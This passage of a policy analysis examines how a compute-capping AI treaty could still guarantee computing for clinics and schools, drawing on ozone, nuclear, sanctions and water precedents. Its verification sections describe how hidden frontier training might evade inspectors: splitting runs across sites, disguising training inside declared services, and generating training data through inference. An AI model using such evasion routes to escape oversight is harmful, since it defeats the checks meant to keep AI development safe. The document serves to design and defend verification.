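That reassurance does not apply to MIRI's draft, which restricts research into more efficient chips and better manufacturing. Without the ban, a 30% yearly fall in prices would reduce the schools' bill from $54 million to about $19 million after three years. If the ban stopped prices from falling at all, the bill would stay at $54 million. Restrictions on research into better AI methods would also slow the arrival of small models that can do the work of large ones, so each lesson would keep needing as much computing as before. A poor country could lose more by missing these savings than from any fee or inspection. The draft also lets the governing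 council limit yearly chip production to replacements and a modest expansion, which might leave too few chips for countries just starting to buy them.

Clinics would probably suffer less from the freeze in model quality, since a better model would have done little about the symptoms that health workers missed in Kano. Medical knowledge changes, but a ministry could add new guidelines to a 70-billion-parameter model and stay well within the free range. Speakers of languages that current models handle badly have more to lose. If further training could not make an old model fluent, they might have to wait until the cap ended for a tutor or medical adviser as good as the English one.

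### Chips that a cap could free

A limit on research and training could free many chips for services. Suppose a company has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the estimate for OpenAI, and uses half of them for research. A rule that 80% must serve customers would move 510,000 chips to inference. That is more than the 410,000 needed to supply clinics and schools in every low- and middle-income country, according to the earlier estimate, which assumed a 37-billion-parameter model.

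Schools would still have to compete with banks and advertisers for those chips, but a sudden increase in supply would lower the price for everyone. A treaty could also reserve part of the released capacity for public services. A compute floor would be easy to create at that point because the company would not have to take chips from existing customers.

The benefit might not last. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, and investors buy many of them hoping to profit from the next model. If a cap removed that hope, companies might order fewer replacements. Prices would then depend on whether supply shrank faster than demand. A temporary training limit without a production limit is best for clinics. A long freeze on both training and chip production could eventually leave them worse off than no cap.

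### American limits on chip exports

The nearest thing to a worldwide limit on AI chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out. Most of the world, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, fell into the middle group, Tier 2, and faced caps.

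Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the rule was meant to keep frontier model training in the United States and trusted countries, and to make other countries dependent on American technology before China could offer an alternative. Large American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half their computing in the United States. Data centre operators in Tier 2 could get more chips by becoming "verified end users", but cloud companies seeking that status had to submit a plan to limit Chinese equipment. The rule therefore had partly commercial and strategic aims, unlike a treaty meant to slow AI everywhere.

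Each Tier 2 country could import roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027 under the ordinary cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 a year per buyer needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. The clinics of a country of 50 million could have bought their 36 chips at once. Its schools could have bought their 3,100 over two years, or sooner under the national cap. The exemption would have been simple to run because nobody would have had to prove that the chips were for children, but an advertising company could have used it too.

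The national cap did not depend on population. With the same needs per person, India's clinics and schools would require about 88,000 H100s, well over the limit of 50,000, while a country of one million would require about 63 under the same limit. Small orders could have made up India's shortfall if each state's education department counted as a separate buyer. A per-person cap would fit basic needs better, but it would also let the most populous countries build the largest clusters.

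The small-order exemption allowed 1,700 H100s, about 100 times as many chips as the 16 that MIRI would leave unmonitored. At 40% of their top speed, those H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 17 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^26. Whether such an exemption is safe depends on whether training runs become dangerous at 10^24 FLOP or only at 10^26. Like MIRI's 16-chip limit, a small-order exemption in a lasting treaty would have to shrink as training methods improved, or come with inspections.

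The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Since the caps never took effect, nobody learned whether hospitals could have relied on the exemption or whether large buyers would have split their orders to qualify.

Narrower measures followed. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, included export restrictions aimed at China. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's New AI Action Plan Spells Trouble for the Global South* warns that developing countries could end up with neither American cooperation nor affordable Chinese technology. In January 2026, the administration attached conditions to a plan to sell certain chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers must check their customers' identities, make sure those customers do the same with their own customers, and certify that the chips will be physically secure. If governments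 imposed such conditions on every sale, a rural hospital with a poorly guarded server room might fail them, even if its use of the chips were harmless.

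## How earlier regimes separated essential uses from others

Before anyone proposed limiting AI chips, governments had to decide which uses of ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear technology, embargoed goods and scarce water deserved protection. They gave the decision to different people, who applied different tests, and some results were much better than others.

### Asthma inhalers under the Montreal Protocol

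Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, in refrigerators, spray cans and asthma inhalers, where the gas carries the drug into the lungs. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its amendments, industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing CFCs by 1996. According to APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs*, patients who depended on CFC inhalers could not yet get replacements. The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) put the amount of CFCs needed at about 10,000 tonnes a year for some 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each.

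The protocol's members had agreed a test for such cases in 1992, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety or "critical for the functioning of society", and only if it has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Duus-Otterström's definition of subsistence emissions has almost the same structure, with a condition about need followed by one about alternatives. But the decision includes cultural and intellectual life in the functioning of society, so it could cover a national archive that no vital interest depends on. Even for an essential use, governments may allow new production only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the amount and existing stocks cannot supply it.

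A government that wants an exemption must nominate the use at least nine months before the meeting that decides on it. A panel of technical experts then advises on the quantity, how long the need will last and how to make alternatives available sooner. The panel also reconsiders uses that qualified in earlier years. All the members decide together, and each government divides its share among companies. For 2007, for instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency allotted 167 tonnes for inhalers, according to its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*.

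The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* gives the totals that members approved for all essential uses of CFCs, not only inhalers.

| Year | CFCs approved (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 |
| 2000 | 8,367 |
| 2004 | 7,720 |
| 2005 | 3,321 |
| 2009 | 682 |
| 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2015 | 258 |
| 2016 | 0 |

The exemption lasted 20 years, with little progress between 2000 and 2004. The jump in 2010 came when developing countries reached their own deadline. Until then, a grace period had let them keep using CFCs for their "basic domestic needs", and the protocol had let factories elsewhere produce extra to supply them. Some of these countries still had companies making CFC inhalers at the deadline, so the grace period had postponed their difficulty without solving it. TEAP, the expert panel, warned in its *Final Report on Decision XX/4* (2009) that supplies of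 suitable gas were uncertain after 2009, and suggested using stockpiles that their owners would otherwise destroy.

Governments also seem to have asked for more than they needed. Inhalers used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs at their peak in 1997 and 300 tonnes in 2013, according to *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols* (2015). The approved totals for those years were 13,531 and 696 tonnes. Other uses and old stocks may explain part of the gap. Any overestimate did little harm, because unreleased gas does not damage the ozone layer. Spare chips are riskier because a government could use them for AI training. A treaty body should therefore start with a modest allowance and add to it when records show that clinics have run short.

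Much of this procedure would suit a compute floor. Governments would request a stated amount of computing for a named service, independent experts would check whether a smaller model could do the job, and the approval would expire unless renewed. But nine months is a long time for a clinic to wait, so the most common health services would need standing approval.

The ozone treaty's grace period would work less well for AI. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chemicals released over many years, so the world could tolerate a late start by countries that used little. But a single training run might produce a dangerous model, so exempting some countries from the training ceiling for ten years could defeat its purpose. Poorer countries could still have extra time to register their chips or move them to inspected buildings.

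Countries were able to end the inhaler exemption because another gas could replace the old propellant. Almost all the new propellant is HFC-134a, which does not deplete the ozone layer but is a strong greenhouse gas. Language models have no such substitute for computing. Better methods may lower a compute floor, but they are unlikely to remove the need for one.

### Nuclear energy and the enrichment dispute

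Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy peacefully. All members hold this right equally, as long as they follow the rules against spreading weapons in Articles I and II. Article IV also calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, as New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* explains. Whether an activity is allowed therefore depends on its purpose. The treaty does not list the equipment that a peaceful country may own, and although the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material, no one has clear authority to settle what the right includes.

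The dispute is mostly about enrichment. In natural uranium, about seven atoms in every thousand are of the type that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant removes most of the others. Removing about 825 of the original thousand atoms leaves about seven useful atoms in 175, which is enough for typical power reactor fuel. Removing only about 167 more leaves about seven in eight, which is weapons material. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a country that has made reactor fuel has done roughly three quarters of the work needed to make weapons material, and it can do the rest with the same kind of machines.

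The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* reports that some countries sought explicit recognition of a right to enrich during the drafting of the treaty and have sought it since. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* points out that the drafters knew about enrichment technology but chose not to name it, because naming it would have given every member legal authority to develop the whole fuel cycle. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) concluded that the treaty neither granted an explicit right to enrichment technology nor specifically banned it, and that all rights under the treaty depended on not making weapons.

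Iran has relied on Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to defend its enrichment plants. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, rejects this argument in *Obama's chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights* (2009). He reads the article as a right to nuclear energy itself, rather than to any technology a country says it wants for peaceful purposes. From 2006, the UN Security Council passed six resolutions instructing Iran to suspend enrichment. *Does Iran Have an "Inalienable Right" to Enrich Uranium?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that these resolutions override any privilege under the treaty. *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right* (2013), from Arms Control Law, disagrees. Obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those in other treaties, but it argues that this rule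 applies to conflicts between obligations, not to a country's rights.

The treaty's wording was still a problem more than half a century after it took effect. Shortly before the 2026 review conference, Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’*, called it unfortunate that the treaty does not mention enrichment. Ford's reading fits the words "nuclear energy" well, but if suppliers refuse to sell fuel to a country that cannot make its own, a right to produce energy is of little use to it.

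An AI treaty that recognised a right to "peaceful AI" would invite the same argument. One government would read it as a right to a medical adviser, another as a right to a 10,000-chip data centre, and both could quote the text. Ford's distinction between the energy and the technology is similar to the choice between guaranteeing a working AI service and guaranteeing chips. Negotiators who mean to guarantee only the service should put that in writing before anyone signs. They should also specify which chips a country may own and what training it may do, because countries will resent a restriction more if they discover it later.

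Compute is easier to control than uranium in one respect, because a million AI medical consultations produce nothing that would help to train a frontier model, whereas a stock of reactor fuel brings a country closer to a bomb. Compute is harder to control in that an operator can switch chips from consultations to training within minutes, without leaving any material for inspectors to weigh, while an enrichment plant needs time to turn fuel into weapons material and inspectors can weigh the uranium.

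### Humanitarian goods for Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned most trade with it. By 1995 the average Iraqi was eating about 1,275 calories a day, against a standard requirement of 2,100, according to UN figures in *Oil for Food*, a report by GAO, the American government's auditor. The Council then allowed Iraq to sell limited amounts of oil to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods, with the money held in an account that the UN controlled. The first supplies arrived in March 1997.

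Iraq's government chose the suppliers and negotiated the contracts. A committee of Security Council members then checked whether the goods were "dual-use", meaning they could also serve a military purpose. Any one member could put a contract on hold while it asked questions. Members often had grounds for asking, because a water pump or a piece of laboratory equipment can be essential to a hospital and also useful to a weapons programme.

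Sevan (2000), the head of the programme, told the Council in *Introductory statement by Benon V. Sevan* that 1,374 applications worth $2.5 billion were on hold on 30 November 2000, or 15% by value of everything the committee had received. The share on hold was 20% for water and sanitation, 22% for education and 45% for telecommunications. In 193 of the applications, some members disagreed with the UN's own experts about whether goods were on the official dual-use list. The disputed goods included trucks that the programme needed to distribute supplies.

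In October 1999, a delegation placed a hold on a blood gas analyser, which doctors use to check how well a patient is breathing. The committee released it nearly nine months later, in July 2000, on condition that UN observers check who used it and for what. But Iraq's central bank never asked for the letter of credit needed to buy the machine. Sevan (2001), in *Statement by Benon V. Sevan*, cited this case to show that Iraq's government also caused delays. At the end of June 2001, another 731 approved applications had been waiting an average of 73 days for the central bank.

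A hold on a small part could also make a large piece of equipment useless. CASI, a campaign group opposed to the sanctions, quoted Secretary-General Kofi Annan as reporting that the electrical contracts on hold were for "the most critical components and spare parts". Much of the equipment that had already arrived did not work without them.

From 1999, UN staff could clear goods on pre-approved lists without sending each contract to the committee, and by November 2000 they had cleared 1,344 applications worth $2.9 billion this way. The committee also approved or released 554 applications, worth about $1 billion, on condition that observers track the goods to their users. Even so, contracts worth $3.3 billion were on hold by July 2001.

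GAO concluded that the sanctions and the Oil-for-Food programme together averted a humanitarian crisis and limited Iraq's purchases of dual-use goods. But Iraq's government illicitly obtained between $7.4 billion and $12.8 billion through smuggling, surcharges on oil and kickbacks from suppliers. Observers had to travel with government escorts and, according to a former UN official, could not make random spot checks. The UN sanctions committee had spent months questioning individual machines, while the largest abuse involved money. Inspectors could make a similar mistake by checking a hospital's chips while its government secretly rented a much larger cluster abroad.

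The MIRI draft would repeat the committee's weakness, because either American or Chinese inspectors could block a training run. For hardware, a treaty could copy the pre-approved lists by clearing a standard clinic server together with its spare parts, network equipment and software. If a country objected to a shipment, the clinic could use the server under observation until experts settled the matter.

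### A standing exemption from UN sanctions

In December 2022, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, under which payments, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid or basic human needs "are permitted and not a violation of the asset freeze", as quoted in the Global Observatory's *Milestone in the Security Council* (2022). An asset freeze forbids people to provide money or other resources to those on a sanctions list. Fourteen members voted for the resolution and India abstained. The exemption also applies to new sanctions regimes unless the Council decides otherwise, according to HLS PILAC's *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023), so aid groups do not have to argue for it each time.

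The humanitarian exemption in UN Security Council Resolution 2664 would not have allowed water pumps into Iraq, because they fell under a trade embargo. The International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) notes that the exemption covers only asset freezes and specified categories. A compute treaty that copied the resolution's wording might exempt only UN agencies and aid groups, which would leave out most of the world's public clinics. Covering a health ministry would require broader wording.

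### Who sets the size of a water allowance

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to "sufficient water" and requires the government to take reasonable steps towards it within its available resources. A national regulation sets the minimum at 25 litres per person per day or six kilolitres per household per month. Johannesburg gave every household with a metered connection its first six kilolitres each month free. In Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, the city installed prepaid meters, which cut off the water when a household had used its free allowance and had no credit.

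Five residents, led by Lindiwe Mazibuko, sued in 2006 for 50 litres of water per person per day. The High Court agreed in 2008. The Supreme Court of Appeal reduced the amount to 42 litres in March 2009. That October, the Constitutional Court declined to set any figure and upheld both the city's policy and its meters.

Writing for a unanimous court in *Lindiwe Mazibuko vs City of Johannesburg*, Justice O'Regan (2009) held that the constitution requires reasonable progress and does not entitle people to claim a given quantity of water at once. She also reasoned that elected governments are better placed than judges to study social conditions and budgets, and that voters can hold them to account for the targets they choose. The experts in the case had disagreed about how much water was sufficient. A footnote in the judgment cites the three duties in Shue's *Basic Rights* but leaves open whether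 every right in the constitution contains all three.

The court held that a government must explain its policy, keep reviewing it and provide for those in the most desperate need. O'Regan wrote that the court might well have found the policy unreasonable if the city had never offered poor households more. The city had added four kilolitres a month for registered poor households after the residents sued, and had created a yearly reserve for emergencies. The judgment nonetheless dismayed many activists, according to ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*.

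They had reason to be, because the two versions of the national minimum match only for a household of eight. Six kilolitres a month is 200 litres a day, which gives each person much more in a small household than on a plot where several families share a connection. The table also shows the largest allowance in Johannesburg Water's 2026/27 tariffs, 15 kilolitres for the poorest registered households.

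| People sharing the connection | Litres each per day from 6 kilolitres a month | From 15 kilolitres a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (average Johannesburg household in 2001) | 63 | 156 |
| 8.8 (average plot in Phiri) | 23 | 57 |
| 20 (the Mazibuko plot) | 10 | 25 |

The city argued that it could not keep track of how many people lived on each plot, and the court accepted this. That argument would not apply to a compute treaty, because national populations are fairly easy to estimate. The treaty could set an allowance per person, with a minimum large enough to run one complete model.

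Registration was a serious obstacle. When the case began, only about 118,000 of the at least 500,000 Johannesburg households that qualified as poor had registered. In September 2025, the South African National Treasury's *Joint Circular on the Implementation of the Free Basic Services (FBS) Programme* reported that the government was funding free services for 11.2 million poor households nationwide, but that municipalities had registered only 2.8 million. A compute floor that required each clinic to apply might miss most rural clinics in the same way, so the ministry should be able to enrol them all at once.

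The court's trust in elected officials is a poor guide for a global cap. Johannesburg's residents can vote out a city council that sets their water allowance too low, but patients in Malawi have no vote over the American or Chinese officials who would control the governing council in the MIRI draft. The treaty should therefore state a minimum level of service. A panel that included countries relying on that minimum could then use the court's method and require the governing council to publish its reasons and reconsider an unreasonable figure.

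### Comparing the four

| Regime | Clarity of the test | Substitutes | Diversion to other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Broad wording, but members approved a set tonnage | Scarce in 1996, widely available by 2015 | Did no more damage per tonne |
| Nuclear energy | Depends on purpose and does not mention enrichment | Countries can buy fuel made abroad | Easy with the same machines, and extremely dangerous |
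| Iraq | Dual-use lists that members disputed | Few for pumps and spare parts | Possible with some goods, though the largest known abuse involved money |
| Free water | A fixed number of litres | None for drinking and washing | Easy but mostly harmless |

The wording of the ozone test is not much clearer than that of Article IV. "Critical for the functioning of society" could mean almost anything. The test worked because members, advised by experts, approved a specific number of tonnes for a particular purpose until a set date. The Iraq committee had detailed lists, but these did not prevent disputes while one delegation could block a contract. For compute, agreeing on quantities and on who decides is therefore probably more important than perfecting the definition of an essential use.

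Substitutes allowed the ozone exemption to end without leaving patients untreated. Compute has partial substitutes in smaller models and ordinary software, so the guaranteed minimum can shrink over time. Water is a better comparison for the remaining need, because nobody expects the need for water to disappear. The useful questions are how much each person should get and how often to review the amount.

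The risk that chips will be diverted to frontier training grows with their number. The 36 H100s that would serve the clinics of a country of 50 million would need more than 200 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of their top speed. With present methods, they pose little risk, so they can have a fixed allowance with light checks, like the allowances for water. The 3,100 chips for schools could finish the same run in under three years, and sooner as methods improve. Their risk is closer to that of an enrichment plant, and most countries that use nuclear power buy their fuel from abroad instead of building one. Schools could likewise use computing from abroad if the treaty protects them against a supplier that stops selling.

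## Telling protected computing from restricted computing

Inspectors have to check that the chips a country uses for its schools, at home or abroad, are running a tutor and not training a frontier model. Both tasks use the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors need other evidence. They could look at the amount of computing, the type of work, the owner's declared purpose, or the user's identity.

| Where the line runs | What an inspector must observe | What it wrongly allows | What it wrongly blocks |
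|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the cluster or training run | The number of chips, the links between them and how long they run | Small clusters that work together, and dangerous models that need little compute | A large school service that trains nothing |
| Type of workload | The software, or physical traces of it such as power use | Running a dangerous model, or running a safe one to produce training data | Fine-tuning a medical adviser in a local language |
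| Declared purpose | Code, data and results, to see whether they match the declaration | A general model that a company trains under a medical label | Honest work that is badly documented or hard to classify |
| Identity of the user | Who sends the requests and receives the results | A ministry that lends its access to an AI developer | Private clinics and charities missing from the official list |

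The size and type of a workload are evidence of how dangerous it is, but not of how much the user needs it. The user's purpose and identity are better evidence of need, but they are easier to misstate.

### Why size is not enough

Inspectors can count chips, which makes size the most attractive place to draw the line. But the schools and clinics of a country of 50 million need about 3,100 H100s, by the earlier estimate, and MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would complete such a run in

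10^24 ÷ (3,100 × 989 trillion × 40%) ≈ 815,000 seconds, or about nine days.

The ministry would not have to cancel lessons. The chips are in use for eight hours on school days, so they could finish the run in about two weeks of nights. Four runs would fit in a six-week holiday.

To stop any cluster from completing such a run within a year, a treaty would have to limit each cluster to about 80 H100s. The 36 chips that serve clinics would fit under that limit, but the schools need about 40 times as many chips as it allows. Raising the limit to 3,100 would accommodate the schools, but it would also let any company with a cluster that size complete a run above the ceiling every nine days.

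Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered exempting small clusters to spare harmless users the burden of inspection. They found an exemption hard to justify even for sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips, because developers are learning to train one model across distant sites that exchange data less often and in compressed form. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could in effect work as one site with 100,000, and a government could probably afford this even if it added 30% to the cost. A year later, MIRI's draft exempted only clusters of up to 16 H100s.

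Some dangerous models are also small. *Beyond Compute* points out that biological design tools such as AlphaFold use far less computing than advanced language models. Developers can also improve a modest language model after training by letting it attempt a problem thousands of times. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, took 90 to 99% of all training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the compute used in that stage was then a reasonable guide to a model's abilities. It has become a worse guide because developers now rely more on later training in reasoning and on data that other models generate.

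Counting chips is also less exact than it looks. The same chips can deliver very different amounts of useful computing depending on their software and network, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how cheaper training lets more people reach a given level of capability. A size limit can therefore identify the leading developers fairly well, but it will miss a growing number of others. It is more useful for deciding how closely to inspect a site than whether the site may operate.

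### How training and inference overlap

A treaty could instead restrict training and let people run finished models (inference) freely. This would suit clinics, which mostly do inference. But developers now do a lot of inference in order to train.

To teach a model to reason, for example, a developer can have it write many answers to a problem, check which are right, and adjust the parameters to make such answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference. Suppose the model writes 16 answers of equal length to each problem and the developer trains only on the best one. Training takes three times as many operations per token as inference, so 16 of every 19 operations, or 84%, are inference. If the chips reach 20% of their top speed when writing and 40% when training, writing takes up 91% of the chip time, all of which an inspector who counted only the training would miss.

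Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that generating data might come to account for most of the cost of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) questions whether the distinction between training and inference will remain a reliable boundary, and notes that nobody has produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even a total ban on training would leave companies free to generate data and store it until the ban ended.

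Public services can also produce training data. If a tutor explains fractions and the pupil then solves the next problem, the conversation records an explanation that worked. At 20,000 tokens each per school day, the 12 million pupils in the illustrative country would use about 46 trillion tokens a year, three times the 15 trillion in the earlier example of a national model. Much of this text would be repetitive, but a company that ran tutors for several countries would have valuable material for its next model.

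Lifland and colleagues want companies to agree not to train on customers' data and not to buy AI-generated data from outside. A treaty should impose both conditions on anyone who supplies a compute floor. The ministry would need an exception to the first condition, because its pupils' conversations may be the best available text for improving a tutor in their language.

Another idea is to give public services chips that can only do inference. Some chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, already specialise in inference, but Scher and Thiergart thought that people could probably adapt some of them to training without much effort. They estimated that a chip designed to be bad at training would take at least two years to develop, plus time for mass production, and might be impossible to secure against a determined government. The case for such chips has since weakened, because they could still generate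 training data for a model trained on other chips. They might still suit schools, since a ministry with only these chips would struggle to finish a frontier model by itself.

### Checking chips from outside

Inspectors may be able to recognise training without reading anyone's conversations. Chips draw power and move data differently when training a model than when answering questions. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a program that uses a chip's performance readings to infer whether the chip is training a model.

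In earlier studies of this kind, nobody tried to fool the inspector, which Scher and Thiergart considered a serious gap. They expected that a government could disguise training at a cost it could bear. Researchers have begun to test for this. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine and 680 deliberately deceptive power recordings, each five seconds long, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes recordings of training hidden inside a declared service, the case that matters most for schools. Both projects measured only Nvidia H200 chips, in an instrumented test facility. A data centre with thousands of chips and an uncooperative owner would be a much harder test.

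Public services should be easier to check than laboratories. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could read the code while an approved program runs, record its pattern of power use, and afterwards check only that the pattern still matches. This suits a tutoring service that runs the same model every day better than a laboratory where researchers constantly change their programs. A ministry's software also contains fewer secrets. If the ministry uses a downloadable model, anyone can examine it, and the inspector can watch it answer questions about invented patients.

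A different method, which Scher and Thiergart found especially promising, requires no access to code. The owner divides the chips into groups, or pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. Written questions and answers contain little enough data to pass over the slow connections, but the updates that chips must exchange during a large training run contain too much. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each pod has 128 H100s and an outside link of one megabit per second.

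If the ceiling were as low as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, schools would need smaller pods, because a pod of 128 H100s could reach it on its own in about seven and a half months. A pod of 16 would take five years and could still hold the tutor's model. At full load, it would handle about 43,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is about 0.7 megabits per second, so the slow link would be just fast enough. The country would need 194 of these pods.

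Scher and Thiergart calculated their limit for a model with 405 billion parameters. Smaller models exchange less data, so a low ceiling might require even slower links, which could begin to delay the tutor's answers. The pods would also need a fast connection occasionally, since loading the 405-billion-parameter model through the slow link would take about 75 days. Sending images and video through the slow link would also be a problem. But if the limit applied only to data leaving the pod, a clinic could send in an X-ray and receive a written reading.

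### Asking companies what their computing is for

Power readings cannot show why someone is running a program. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, which are regular reports by AI companies on how they divide their computing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips needs something like these reports. Without them, a company could obey the rules on the computers that auditors see and break them on the rest.

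Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the system would work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For inference, it also logs the model and whether the results feed into training.
2. People and AI systems classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable. They convert different chips to a common unit and estimate how much capacity was idle.
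3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that it classified as not improving capabilities.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company first spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D and 19% on serving customers. After a shift to slow AI progress, it spends 19% on capabilities R&D and 51% on customers. Safety and other non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%, as does computing for programs that watch for misuse. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

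Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its own compute. IFP, an American think tank, proposes moving resources towards inference and new applications, but only if automated AI research passes a risk threshold.

Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They count anything that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They make exceptions so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and outsiders can still use the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than let capabilities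 research through.

That preference makes sense for a leading AI company, which might lose some research time to an auditor's mistake. For a clinic it should be reversed, because a mistaken restriction could leave nurses without advice, while a mistaken permission would release only a few dozen chips. Westover and Sheffield's other principle, that activities using little compute hardly matter, is a better guide for clinics.

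The audit is also less exact than a cap would ideally require. The full version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), says that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. It argues that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, the uncertainty for a company with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be about 100,000 H100s. That is enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, and more than 30 times what the illustrative country's schools need. Inspectors with limited time should begin with the largest companies.

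The disclosures would cover companies' research but would not measure human need. The category for serving customers includes both nurses and advertisers, so clinics might get no more computing even when the category's share rose from 19% to 51%. The log records which account made each request, so if ministries registered the accounts of their clinics and schools, an auditor could add up the computing that went to them.

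### Checking who the user is

With registered accounts, inspectors would not have to judge individual questions, and most governments already have lists of their hospitals and schools. But a list of public institutions would leave out private networks such as Penda. A treaty should let governments add private and charitable providers that serve the same patients.

A registered user could also pass its access to someone else. Usage limits would help. A clinic that has 25,000 visits a year and uses 15,000 tokens per visit needs about 375 million tokens a year, so an auditor would notice a sudden tenfold increase without reading any messages.

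Identity is less useful for finding dangerous users. Some leading developers mostly rent their computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a chip's owner may not be its user. At $2 per chip-hour, anyone could spend about $1.4 million to rent enough H100s for a run of 10^24 FLOP. A rule that named today's leading developers would also miss most of the world's computing. Epoch AI expects that these developers' share may grow much larger within a few years. That would make the rule more effective, but it would still miss newcomers.

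Governments could restrict which models may do AI research, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would, instead of which companies may do it. Such a rule need not affect nurses, because it would restrict only the model's use in AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates limits on research compute as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and favours combining the two if politics allows. An inspector would still have to account for the rest of the company's computing, because otherwise a forbidden model could do research there.

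### Running public services in shared data centres

A ministry could have an outside host run its service. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering tax incentives or infrastructure to universities and small companies that keep their chips in large data centres, or giving them cheap access to computing so that they need no chips of their own. Their proposal is meant to make monitoring easier, and the same approach could work for public services. A host would run approved models for several countries, control what software the chips could load, and give inspectors one building to watch.

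Inspectors would then rely on what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the operator documents enough of the chips' use that the unexplained time is too short for a banned training run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. The 3,100 school chips provide 27 million chip-hours a year, and lessons use only about 4.7 million of them. The other 22 million would be enough for more than 30 banned runs. If the chips stayed on all year, the operator would have to account for over 97% of their time to rule out a banned run.

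Switching the chips off whenever schools are closed would make this much easier. A power meter could confirm that they were off, so inspectors would need to examine only the 4.7 million hours of lessons. They could be wrong about nearly 15% of those hours and still rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP within the year, so the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for would be low enough. With the chips on all year, a 6% error would leave room for two banned runs. Even with the chips off outside school hours, a 6% error would still leave about 4 × 10^23 FLOP unexplained, enough to break the draft's lower limit on further training of finished models.

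A host could deal with idle time more cheaply by sharing one set of chips among three countries in time zones eight hours apart. Each country would then pay for about a third as many chips. The host could rent out the remaining hours, as long as it checked those customers too.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. If disclosures are made every two weeks, a nine-day run might finish before the next one. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that taking several days to detect a violation could be too slow if AI were already improving itself rapidly. The paper is concerned with a country defecting from Plan A, which is a far greater threat than a ministry misusing its school chips. Even so, a host that monitors its chips continuously could stop an unapproved program within minutes, and would be careless not to.

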